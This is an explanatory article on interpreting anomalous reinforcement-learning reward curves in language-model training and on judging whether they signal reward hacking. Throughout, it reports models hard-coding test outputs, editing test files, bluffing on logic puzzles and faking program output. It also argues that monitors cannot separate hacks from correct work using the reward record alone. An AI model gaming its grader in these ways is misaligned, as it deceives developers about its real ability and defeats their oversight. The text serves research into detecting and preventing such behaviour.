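# Anomalous training reward curves: judging whether jumps, early ceilings and split rewards mean reward hacking

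## How training reward is produced, logged and read

A training reward curve plots the average score of a language model's answers at each step of reinforcement learning. In each step, the model answers questions, a program or another model grades the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. AI developers do this after pretraining a model on text, often to improve it at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports that reinforcement learning raised one model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

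Reward normally rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours of training runs, found that an S-shaped curve fits stable runs well. In other runs, reward jumps within a few steps, reaches its ceiling almost at once, or splits into a high cluster and a low one. Any of these patterns can appear because the model has learned to fool its grader, but also because it has learned to do the task, answers leaked into its pretraining data, the training code has a bug, or the questions changed.

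### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch of tasks, or prompts. The model attempts each prompt several times, and these attempts, called *rollouts*, differ because sampling involves chance. For R1-Zero, the model with the AIME gain above, DeepSeek used 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, or 512 rollouts. Khatri and colleagues used 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each. A program called a *verifier* gives each rollout a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it. The *training reward* at that step is the average of these rewards, so if the verifier accepts 128 of 512 rollouts, the training reward is 0.25.

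The algorithm now has to turn rewards into changes to the model. A widely used one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which DeepSeek later used for R1-Zero. GRPO compares each rollout only with the other rollouts on the same prompt. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, rollout i gets the *advantage*

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

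where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Take 16 rollouts of which the verifier accepts four. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each accepted rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens (word fragments) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others, in proportion to the advantage, and a clipping rule limits how much a single update gains from pushing a token's probability further. The next step samples from the changed model.

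Some teams skip the division and use the reward minus the group mean, which here gives +0.75 and −0.25. Khatri and colleagues compared this with two forms of normalisation and found that all three performed similarly.

If only one rollout in 16 passes, its advantage is +3.87, so the update strongly reinforces a rare success. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) points out that this is typical of tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. The advantage formula uses only the rewards, so how a rollout got its 1 has no effect on the update.

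### Where the reward comes from

The simplest source of reward is a verifier that returns 0 or 1. For mathematics, DeepSeek had the model put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and used a rule to compare it with the known answer. For programming contests, DeepSeek ran the model's code against test cases. Researchers call training on such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

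For the many tasks that have no answer key, a team can train a *reward model*, a neural network that learns from comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs, which an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. A reward model's scores have no fixed maximum, so a reward of 4.1 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores that model usually gives. DeepSeek did not use reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large training runs.

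A team can also skip training a grader and give an existing language model a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with scores attached. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a service the company is winding down, gives an example in which a judge model scores explanations of a security policy. A fully correct answer earns 1.0, one with minor omissions 0.75, a partly correct one 0.5, and a wholly wrong one 0. Scores from such a judge tend to cluster at the rubric's few values, so the clusters may only reflect how the rubric is written.

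Reward models, AI judges and verifiers are all stand-ins for what the developer wants, and they err in different ways. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces reward models' errors to surface features that people happened to like, such as an authoritative tone, and AI judges' errors to the judges' own biases. A verifier is more objective but narrow, because it checks only the outcome and not how the model got there.

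Teams often add several rewards together. R1-Zero's reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward for putting its reasoning inside the right tags, weighted equally. If the model answers 20% of questions correctly throughout training while the share of well-formatted rollouts rises from 30% to 100%, the total reward rises from 0.5 to 1.2. The model is no better at mathematics, so each component needs to be plotted alongside the total.

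### Reward hacking

Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the nth prime number, and the test suite calls it with n = 1, 5 and 10. One rollout's function computes the prime. Another rollout's function returns hard-coded answers (2, 11 and 29) for those three inputs. Both pass every test and earn a reward of 1, although the second function doesn't work for any other n.

*Correctness* is whether a rollout does what the task intended, regardless of the verifier's decision. A *hack* is an incorrect rollout that the verifier accepts, and the *hack rate* is the share of all rollouts at a step that are hacks. *Reward hacking* is earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The definition of a hack depends only on the outcome, so it also covers a sincere attempt at a prime-finding program that fails on an input the tests omit. Counting that attempt makes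 sense because it gets the same reward as a program that exploits a flaw in the tests, and the update reinforces both.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show that if the verifier never rejects a correct rollout, training reward equals the share of correct rollouts plus the hack rate. A reward of 0.60 may be 0.55 correct and 0.05 hacks, or 0.10 correct and 0.50 hacks, and they prove that the training record alone is not in general enough to distinguish these cases. Reward can therefore rise while the model gets worse at the task. DeepSeek saw something like this with its helpfulness reward model, whose scores kept rising as the trained model's results on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell.

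### What a team can log

Most training software reports mean reward at every step, and it is usually the first curve people look at. OpenAI warns that mean rewards at different steps are not directly comparable, because each step draws different tasks. As a rough example of the noise this causes, suppose the model passes half of all attempts on average, and pass rates vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.35. With 32 tasks of 16 rollouts each, the mean reward has a standard deviation of about 0.06 from sampling alone, so two neighbouring steps will often differ by 0.1 with no change in the model.

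Reward on *held-out tasks*, which the team uses for measurement but not for training, is much steadier than training reward. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 prompts and sampled 16 rollouts on each, every 100 steps. Since the tasks stay the same, only the sampling adds noise, and under the same assumptions the standard deviation falls to about 0.003. Held-out reward also exposes a model that has only memorised its training answers. The same grader usually scores both sets of tasks, though, so an exploit that works on every task raises both curves. OpenAI therefore advises customers in its guide to inspect the model's behaviour even when the validation reward looks good.

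Averages hide differences between rollouts, so a team should keep every rollout's reward, text and task. The team can then compute *per-prompt pass rates*, the share of rollouts on each task that the verifier accepts. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* does not list these among the trainer's standard metrics, which include the mean and spread of each reward function and the fraction of samples from groups in which every rollout got the same reward. According to verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, a value that stays above about 0.5 for this fraction is a sign of saturated reward or badly chosen difficulty. But the fraction doesn't distinguish a group of 16 passes from a group of 16 failures, which call for opposite responses, so the team needs pass rates to tell them apart.

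A pass rate of zero can have several causes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model trained to repair software, describes using AI judges to examine groups with no successful rollout and work out whether the task was really hard, the instructions were incomplete, the environment was broken or the grading had failed. The developers also looked for identical or nearly identical patches that had received different grades, a test of the verifier that needs only saved rollouts.

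In a pass/fail run, a mean reward of 0.3 means that the verifier accepted three rollouts in ten. Adding one to every reward in a group would not change the GRPO update, because the algorithm normalises rewards within each group. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025), a practitioner's guide, calls the reward curve the primary indicator of whether learning is happening, but later calls absolute reward values meaningless under GRPO. The later claim is right about the update but goes too far for someone reading a pass/fail run.

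### Three shapes

A *jump* is a rise in mean training reward that happens within a small part of the run, is several times larger than the ordinary scatter between steps, and does not follow from the earlier trend. For example, if reward stays between 0.17 and 0.29 for 300 steps, then reaches 0.70 by step 320 and stays there, the rise of nearly 0.5 is far outside chance for a scatter of 0.06. A single step at 0.38 followed by a return to 0.24 is noise. Jumps can have innocent causes that the curve does not show. R1-Zero's performance and response length both jumped at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum rollout length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

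*Early saturation* is reward reaching its ceiling much sooner than the difficulty of the tasks would suggest. The ceiling is the level at which the curve flattens, and it is often below 1. The best recipe of Khatri and colleagues, for example, was heading for about 0.61 on their mathematics problems. If comparable models needed 1,500 steps to flatten out near 0.60 on some set of problems, a new run that is at 0.97 by step 120 has saturated early. Speed alone is not enough to call saturation early, because easy tasks saturate quickly in healthy runs. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, R1-Zero soon reached 0.90 to 0.95 on the three easier levels and stayed there, while on the hardest level it climbed from about 0.55 to 0.90 over training. Judging whether a run saturated too soon requires some measure of what the model could already do at the start, such as pass@k, the probability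 that at least one of k rollouts on a task is accepted, averaged over tasks.

*Bimodal rewards* are scores that fall into two separate clusters. A pass/fail verifier scores every rollout 0 or 1, so the rollout scores form two clusters from the first step, and bimodality is informative only in per-prompt pass rates. With 32 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, a mean reward of 0.50 can come from about 8 rollouts passing on every prompt, or from a bimodal split in which nearly all rollouts pass on 16 prompts and almost none pass on the other 16.

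Scores from a reward model or a judge can split into clusters. If 472 of 512 rollouts score around 2 and the other 40 score around 6, the mean is 2.3, barely above the main cluster, and a team that logs only the mean could miss the group at 6. The documentation of one monitoring tool, *Reward hacking proxy*, calls such clusters "normal" and "hacked" rewards, but these labels are a guess, since splits also have causes other than hacking.

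Each shape has five possible explanations: reward hacking, a real gain in ability, *contamination* (the benchmark problems or their answers were already in the pretraining data), a fault in the training system, or a change in the mix of tasks. The effect of the task mix is easy to underestimate. If a model passes 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and the easy share of the batch goes from 30% to 70%, mean reward rises from 0.41 to 0.69 even though the model has not improved.

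| Explanation | Jump | Early saturation | Bimodal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | An exploit spreads through the rollouts | An exploit works on nearly every task | An exploit works on some tasks, or appears in some rollouts |
| Real gain | The model picks up a method that many tasks share | The tasks were within easy reach | The model masters one kind of task before another |
| Contamination | Training brings out memorised answers | The model knew most answers at the start | Memorised tasks pass and unfamiliar ones fail |
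| Training fault | A software change alters how the system computes scores | Numerical errors stall learning at a low level | Broken environments fail every rollout on some tasks |
| Task mix | Easier tasks enter the batch | Most of the tasks are easy | Easy and hard tasks, or two scoring scales, sit side by side |

More than one explanation can be true of the same run. For example, a jump in reward from 0.25 to 0.70 might include 0.15 from new ability and 0.30 from a hack that appeared at about the same time.

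## Why the reward record alone cannot separate cheating from learning

As long as the verifier accepts all correct work, training reward (p) is the share of correct rollouts (p_G) plus the hack rate (p_H):

p = p_G + p_H

Two runs with 512 rollouts per step can both show reward rising from 0.32 to 0.70. In run A, p_G falls from 0.30 to 0.25 while p_H rises from 0.02 to 0.45. In run B, the model never hacks, and the whole increase comes from correct work.

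| | Run A, start | Run A, end | Run B, start | Run B, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts | 154 | 128 | 164 | 358 |
| Hacks | 10 | 230 | 0 | 0 |
| Training reward | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.70 |

The reward curves are identical. With nothing else to go on, the final share of correct rollouts could be anywhere from 0 to 0.70.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Let q be the *hacked share*, the fraction of accepted rollouts that are hacks. In run A the hacked share goes from 0.06 to 0.64. The share of correct rollouts equals p(1 − q), so it grows when the verifier accepts more rollouts and shrinks when hacks make up more of what it accepts. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training exactly when, at some moment,

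p · q̇ > (1 − q) · ṗ

where a dot marks a rate of change. The left side is the correctness lost as hacks displace correct work, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. Suppose the verifier accepts half of all rollouts and a fifth of those are hacks. If acceptance grows by 0.01 per step, correctness gains 0.008. If the hacked share grows by 0.02 per step, correctness loses 0.010. Reward goes up, and correctness goes down by about 0.002 per step.

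The proof uses *gradient flow*, an idealised form of training in which the model changes continuously in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Within that idealisation they also derive what makes the hacked share grow. Let z = log(p_H / p_G), which rises and falls with q. Then

ż = p(1 − p) [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions in the model's parameters that most quickly raise the log-probability of the correct, hacked and rejected rollouts, respectively. The hacked share grows whenever the bracketed term is positive.

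The second term in the bracket is *hack bias*. Hacks earn reward, so they contribute to every update in proportion to their share of the accepted rollouts. This term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same, so hacking can lead to more hacking. The first term is *correctness-to-hack leakage*, which can have either sign. It is positive when the change that favours correct rollouts over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct rollouts. For example, a model that learns to return output of the right type may also get better at returning hard-coded output. When leakage is negative, learning to solve the task moves the model away from the hack.

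Moya and colleagues watched the two terms compete in contextual bandits, which are simple problems where a system sees a prompt, picks one answer and collects a reward. There were eight prompts with 48 possible answers each, and the verifier initially accepted two thirds of the system's choices. Leakage started at −1 and hack bias at four times the hacked share:

- With a starting hacked share of 0.1, the bias was 0.4, too weak to overcome the leakage, and reward and correctness rose together.
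- At 0.3 the bias was 1.2, just enough, and correctness rose for a while and then fell as reward kept climbing.
- At 0.5 the bias was 2, and correctness fell from the start.

A small neural network gave the same three outcomes. The researchers then kept the hacked share at 0.3 and changed only the features of the rejected answers, which changed the leakage. Correctness began to fall almost at once when leakage was +1, but rose throughout when it was −3. So two runs can start with the same reward and the same number of hacks and still end very differently.

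The kind of hack matters as well as the number. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in a verifier for arithmetic problems. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning, and correctness levelled off below that of a run without the flaw. When the accepted word was "python", the model began writing imitation program output with arbitrary numbers, and correctness fell to nearly zero.

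### Why no monitor can detect hacks from the record

Moya and colleagues define a monitor as any algorithm that reads the training record and decides whether to raise an alarm. The record contains every prompt, the full text of every rollout, every reward, and the model's probabilities and gradients at every step, but its only information about correctness is the verifier's decisions.

Two training runs could have identical rollouts and rewards but differ in what counts as correct, so that every accepted rollout is correct in one and some are hacks in the other.

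1. Both worlds start with the same model, the same tasks and the same random draws, so the model writes the same rollouts.
2. The verifier is the same program in both, so it returns the same rewards.
3. The update depends only on the rollouts and their rewards, so both models change in the same way.
4. The next step therefore starts from identical models, and the two records match all the way to the end of training.
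5. The monitor reads the same record in both worlds and gives the same answer. If it raises the alarm, it is wrong in the first world, and if it stays silent, it is wrong in the second.

Averaged over the random draws, the reward record has the same distribution in both worlds, so a monitor that catches hacks in the second world 90% of the time also raises a false alarm in the first world 90% of the time. A longer record doesn't help, because the records in the two worlds keep matching for as long as training continues.

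This result is stronger than the example of runs A and B. Those runs would contain different rollouts, and someone who read them could probably tell which was which. The proof covers a single set of rollouts judged by two standards of correctness. Suppose a task asks for "the values in order", and a rollout's program removes duplicates before it sorts. The tests contain no duplicates, so the program passes. It is correct if the task's author wanted distinct values and a hack if the author wanted all of them, but the reward record is the same in both cases.

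Even if a monitor knows that some accepted rollouts are hacks, it cannot tell which ones from the reward record alone. Moya and colleagues take a standard under which some accepted rollouts are correct and others are hacks, then swap the two labels. The record stays the same, so for any accepted rollout, the monitor's guess is wrong at least half the time under one of the two standards. The swap also shows that no update can be guaranteed, from the record alone, to reduce hacks without losing correct rollouts, because an update that reduces hacks under one standard reduces correct rollouts under the other. A common safeguard, a penalty for moving far from a reference model, limits how much the hack rate can change but does not determine whether it rises or falls.

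### Runs in which correctness was known

Moya and colleagues tested how far reward and correctness can separate in a language model by giving Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, a task with a deliberately weak verifier. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a rule table, but the verifier checked only the last two of the resulting twelve. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last pair and an error earlier on, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the verifier with a wrong answer. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and wrong answers, then ran GRPO for 20 steps of 16 rollouts. On test prompts, averaged over five runs, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Both changes occurred in every run.

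They then trained again from the same starting model, this time using audits to label accepted rollouts and a correction that pushed the model away from those labeled as hacks. Acceptance finished at 98.9% and correctness at 97.2%. By reward, the two sets of runs started at the same point and finished half a point apart. This is an extreme case by design, since the researchers had taught the model to copy hints and 56% of accepted answers were already hacks before reinforcement learning began.

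Models can also respond differently to the same flawed verifier. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on an arithmetic puzzle where a model could either find an expression that equals a target number or edit the files that hold the target and the test. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers could tell the two groups apart because they computed a true score and kept it out of training.

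Hacks need not change the shape of the reward curve. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks, once with the benchmark's original tests (about three per task) and once with about a hundred extra tests per task. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but the two versions ended 0.2 points apart on held-out tasks. About 15% of the rollouts that the original tests accepted failed the extra ones, and this share barely changed over 400 steps. Zhang examined all of these failures and attributed just under half to wrong code, and much of the rest to causes such as faulty extra tests. So roughly 7% of the accepted rollouts were hacks throughout training, which raised the whole curve without adding a jump.

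### What the argument assumes

The detection result concerns guarantees, which must hold under every possible labelling of the accepted rollouts, including absurd ones. In the earlier prime-number example, one permitted labelling treats the function that computes primes as a hack and the function that returns 2, 11 and 29 as correct. People would reject that labelling because of what they know about primes, but the proof leaves such knowledge out. Moya and colleagues say that their result does not mean every monitor fails on every task. Once knowledge of the task rules out one of the two worlds in the proof, the proof no longer applies.

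Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that without some assumption about how reward can go wrong, no agent can be sure of doing well. In their example, a robot gets high reward for standing in a shower and could bake cakes instead, but it cannot tell from the rewards alone which of the two rewards is corrupt.

The assumption that the verifier accepts all correct work is more doubtful. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote known answers to mathematics problems without changing their meaning and ran them through four widely used verifiers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. For one common configuration, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could cause a rejection. These percentages do not carry over to a training run, because models don't produce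 such variants at the rates Xin did.

False rejections don't affect the impossibility result, since they only add to the possible labellings. But they break the equation p = p_G + p_H, and reward can then rise in another way. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems throughout training, and the verifier rejects half of its correct answers because of a trailing full stop. Reward starts at 0.30 and rises to 0.60 when the model learns to drop the full stop, although the model hasn't hacked the verifier or learned any new mathematics. Egashira and colleagues produced an extreme case with a verifier that rejected every answer in English, so reward started near zero. One model learned to answer in Chinese, another learned to confuse the language detector, and after a delay both improved at arithmetic.

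### Where outside knowledge comes in

People who judge training runs usually know things that the proof excludes, which may include what a cheating answer looks like. In Countdown-Code, an honest solution has no reason to edit the test file or change the target, so, as Khalifa and colleagues point out, comparing the files before and after is enough to catch the cheating without checking any arithmetic. In Huang, Zeng and colleagues' *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a model trained against a small AI verifier learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish. The verifier accepted these answers, but anyone who read a few would know they were not mathematics.

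Even sophisticated detectors need someone to inspect rollouts. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that computes how training on each rollout would change the model and sorts the rollouts into two clusters. This uses only the kind of information in the training record. To decide which cluster contains the hacks, someone has to inspect 16 examples from each (in the paper, a strong language model stood in for an expert). The detector then scored about 80% on code and logic tasks, on a measure that combines missed hacks and false alarms. If the inspector mislabeled the clusters, the detector would flag the honest rollouts instead.

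A team can also test the starting model before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from it and measured how often the original tests accepted programs that failed the extra ones. The tasks where this happened most were largely the ones where hacks later earned reward (rank correlation 0.80).

Other runs are a third source of knowledge. *SimHack* (2026) describes a system that uses a few reference runs to learn how hacking spreads, then predicts when it will start in a new run. The system can also simulate training settings that none of the reference runs used. The same starting model hacked on very different schedules under different settings, and onset also varied between runs that differed only by chance.

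The practical checks on an anomalous run all supply information that the reward record lacks. Measuring pass@k on the starting model shows what it could already solve within k attempts, and learning curves from comparable runs show how fast skill tends to grow without cheating. Audits and strict graders provide correctness labels directly.

The shape of a reward curve becomes evidence once a team knows how often that shape appears in hacking runs and in honest ones. Suppose a team has audited its past runs on similar tasks and found a jump as steep as the present one in 30 of 100 runs with widespread hacking, but in only 2 of 100 honest runs. The jump is then 15 times as likely under widespread hacking. If the team would otherwise expect one run in ten to involve widespread hacking, the odds rise from 1:9 to 15:9, a probability of about 63%. If such jumps were equally common in both groups,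 the probability would stay at 10%, however steep the curve.

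## How a rare strategy takes over and makes reward jump

Jumps appear in honest runs as well as hacking ones because reinforcement learning spreads every rewarded strategy in much the same way. A *strategy* here means any recognisable way of answering, such as solving a problem by induction or hard-coding the expected test outputs. Suppose a model's usual strategy passes 25% of the time and one it rarely tries passes 70%. Each update makes the rare strategy slightly more common, so the next update has more examples of it to reinforce. Reward hardly moves while the better strategy is rare, climbs steeply once a sizeable minority of rollouts use it, and levels off when nearly all of them do.

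### The logistic curve

Let p now stand for the share of rollouts that use the strategy, rather than for training reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact expression for how such a share changes. An update multiplies the probability of each possible rollout by some factor ω, which averages 1 over the rollouts that the model currently produces. Give a rollout the score s = 1 if it uses the strategy and s = 0 if it doesn't. The change in p from one update is then

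Δp = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the update favours rollouts that use the strategy. This is a case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population.

To turn this into a curve, one has to say how ω depends on reward. The simplest choice is ω = 1 + k(r − r̄), where r is the rollout's reward, r̄ is the average reward, and k is a constant for how strongly updates respond to reward. If rollouts that use the strategy earn a on average and the others earn b, the covariance works out to

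Δp = k(a − b) · p(1 − p)

Writing η for k(a − b) and treating training steps as continuous time gives the *logistic equation*:

dp/dt = ηp(1 − p)

For example, let a = 0.9, b = 0.3 and k = 0.4, so η = 0.24. In one step, a strategy's share of rollouts grows by about a quarter of a percentage point if the share is 1%, by about 2 points (0.24 × 0.09) if it is 10%, and by 6 points if it is 50%.

The solution is simplest in terms of log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which rise by η at every step. They are zero when p is one half, so a strategy that starts at a share of p₀ gets there after

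t½ = ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) / η

steps. With η = 0.24, a strategy that starts in one rollout in a thousand takes 29 steps. Suppose that reward is 0.25 without the strategy and 0.70 when every rollout uses it. After 15 steps the strategy's share is 3.5% and reward has risen by less than 0.02, which ordinary scatter would hide. Between steps 25 and 38 its share goes from 29% to 90%, and reward goes from 0.38 to 0.66. The curve shows a long flat stretch and then a jump, although the log-odds rose at the same rate throughout.

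The equation includes the reward gap a − b but not the reason the strategy earns more. A hack and an honest method with the same pass rate and the same starting share would therefore spread at the same speed. Honest strategies do spread like this. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of how post-training improves reasoning, found that reinforcement learning can route different problems to different strategies from the model's pretraining data. It also found that choosing among existing strategies can matter more than improving them.

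The logistic equation makes several assumptions that fail in real runs. It assumes that the reward gap is constant, although the model may get better at either strategy. It also assumes that all tasks are alike, that there are only two strategies, and that batches are large enough for the sampled rollouts to reflect the true shares. Finally, it assumes that k is constant, which GRPO does not guarantee. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows that when GRPO subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the expected push on the log-odds of a two-way choice is proportional to p(1 − p). A strategy at 1% then gets about a ninth of the push it would get at 10%, so it would take off much more slowly than the logistic equation implies. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces this difference because it gives rare successes large advantages. Optimisers such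 as Adam, which rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients, reduce it further. How close a run comes to a constant η should therefore be measured.

### Planted keywords

In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect ran experiments in which it could count the strategy's share exactly. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, for 100 steps with a batch of 128 to write stories about an ancient forest. They secretly added reward whenever a story contained a particular word that the prompt never mentioned. They ran the experiment separately for six words and recorded how often the model used each one before training.

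| Word | Share before training | Observed steps to one half | Logistic estimate (η = 0.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 10 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 17 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 22 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 24 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 | 27 |

The value of η comes from "forgotten" and "midnight". Their starting log-odds differ by 1.68 and they reached one half seven steps apart, which gives 1.68/7 = 0.24 per step. With that value, the formula predicts both observed times to within a step, so a constant η describes these two words well. If η had shrunk in proportion to p(1 − p), "midnight" would have taken over four times as long as "forgotten" to reach one half, but it took 1.6 times as long.

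The formula fails for the rarer words. "Ocean" and "copper" took about twice as long as predicted, and "Tuesday" was still at 47.7% at step 100. Prime Intellect attributes the delay to an early search phase. A batch of 128 stories contains "Tuesday" 0.2 times on average, so about four batches in five have no example of it to reinforce. "Ocean" appears 0.6 times per batch on average, and more than half of batches have none.

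Waiting for the first example accounts for only a small part of the delay. The first story with "Tuesday" appears after about five steps on average, and the first with "ocean" after about two. Training on one such story raises the word's probability only slightly, and the next may be several steps away. Rare strategies also get a weaker push under Bottman and Oblomkov's formula, which probably adds to the delay.

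Poor measurement of the starting shares is another possible cause, though it can't explain "ocean". All six shares are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the researchers sampled 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one of them. That result is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 0.004% and 0.9%. "Ocean" would have needed a true share of about 0.003% to take 44 steps, but finding it in three of 640 stories makes a share below 0.1% unlikely.

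"Tuesday" shows that a strategy that appeared in about one in 640 rollouts can appear in nearly half of them within 100 steps of training. Finding no cheating in a few hundred rollouts sampled before training is therefore little evidence that a run is safe. Prime Intellect goes further and concludes that no hack is too rare for training to find, and that rarity only delays its discovery. Six words in one small model don't establish this for hacks in general, and many real exploits require a sequence of unlikely actions.

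A team that can count a suspicious pattern, such as a call that exits the program before the tests run, can forecast the takeover from the pattern's log-odds. If the pattern is in 2% of rollouts at step 100 and 10% at step 110, its log-odds have risen from −3.9 to −2.2, or 0.17 per step. At that rate, it will reach half of all rollouts at about step 123. At step 110, it could have raised mean reward by no more than 0.10, which the team might still take for noise.

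### Variance at take-off

The factor p(1 − p) in the logistic equation is also the variance across rollouts of a variable that is 1 if a rollout uses the strategy and 0 if it doesn't. It is largest at p = 0.5, so the strategy spreads fastest when half of the rollouts use it. Prime Intellect measured this spread in runs where the planted word was "silver" and the model had to follow rules such as writing exactly five sentences without commas. The share of rollouts containing the word stayed near zero, then climbed to about half over roughly 20 steps. Under the logistic equation with η = 0.24, the share rises from 1% to 50% in 19 steps.

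In every run where the word took over, the variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the word's share passing 50% for good. The share was between 34% and 58% at the peak. The variance then fell towards zero because nearly every rollout contained the word. The researchers could plot the hidden reward because they had planted it. An ordinary team sees only the variance of the total reward, and an honest strategy that spreads from 1% to 99% produces the same peak.

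### Why hacks spread when the real task stops paying

Most training setups give the model some reward for doing the task as well as for exploiting the grader, so a hack has to compete with doing the task. In the "silver" experiments, the total reward was a weighted average of a visible reward for following the rules and a hidden reward for the word. Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the word the same and changed only how it scored rule-following.

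| Scoring of the visible task | Visible reward during training | Steps until half of rollouts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every rule | Near 0 throughout | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one rule is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | 0.67 rising to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | 0.72 rising to 0.90 | 77 |

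The word spread fastest when the model could not raise its visible reward, either because it never passed or because it always did, and more slowly when the model could still improve at the rules.

The GRPO advantage formula offers one explanation, because a tiny flaw in the grader can produce a large advantage when nothing else separates the rollouts. Suppose the hidden reward adds 0.1 to a rollout's score, and one rollout in a group of 16 contains the word. If the other 15 all earn the same visible reward, that rollout gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a lone pass among 16 would. If visible rewards vary with a standard deviation of 0.18, the word contributes only about +0.5.

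All five versions reached one half within 100 steps, so a live task delayed the hack but did not prevent it. Chance could explain the gap between 47 and 58 steps, since repeated runs of one recipe can differ by more than that. The gap between 38 and 77 steps is less likely to be due to chance.

Attempts to block the word "silver" sometimes strengthened the hack. When Prime Intellect added a rule forbidding the letter "v", the hack became stronger, apparently because the rule also excluded many ordinary words and capped the visible reward. Telling the model not to write about metals or metallic colours made the hack take over at step 41 instead of step 64. The researchers suggest that mentioning metals made the model more likely to write "silver" in the first place. A three-billion-parameter model showed the same effect, with the takeover at step 53 instead of step 66.

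The reward gap that drives the hack also narrows when the model can improve at the task. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on logic puzzles, where a model had to decide whether a statement followed from a set of rules. Claiming that it followed earned a fixed reward even without a valid proof, so the model could safely bluff when the statement didn't follow. The honest answer earned a reward only if a checker accepted the supporting work. At the start of training, honest answers earned on average 95% as much reward as bluffs.

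Honesty fell at first in all four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85% as the model learned to write work that the checker accepted. In four comparison runs, honest answers were rewarded at random, with a probability fixed at the model's initial success rate, so improving did not increase the reward. Honesty collapsed in all four. Even with the checker, honesty did not recover within 160 steps in any of three runs on harder puzzles, where honest answers initially earned 92% as much reward as bluffs.

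### When the takeover comes

Hacks on coding tasks are harder to forecast than planted words, because tasks differ and hacks on one can encourage hacks on another. *SimHack*, a project at Google Research, recorded 325 training runs under 33 recipes, each a particular choice of starting model, task order and settings. The runs trained two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, on programming problems with a deliberate flaw in the grading. In most runs, the model could write its own version of the function that tested its code. In the others, the grader checked only the examples shown in the prompt.

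The researchers defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. Their detector also counted some attempts to weaken the tests when the code was correct, so their hack rate covers slightly more than the one defined earlier. Because onset varies by chance, they tried to predict a distribution of onset times for each recipe.

In some comparisons, the model with more hacks at the start reached onset later, contrary to what the logistic formula suggests. One reason is that the hacks that are common at the start are not always the ones that spread. Where the grader checked only the examples, the starting model often wrote sincere but wrong programs that happened to pass, and rarely wrote programs that hard-coded the expected outputs. Hard-coding still eventually dominated, because it works on any problem with visible examples, while a sincere mistake on one problem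 is little help on the next.

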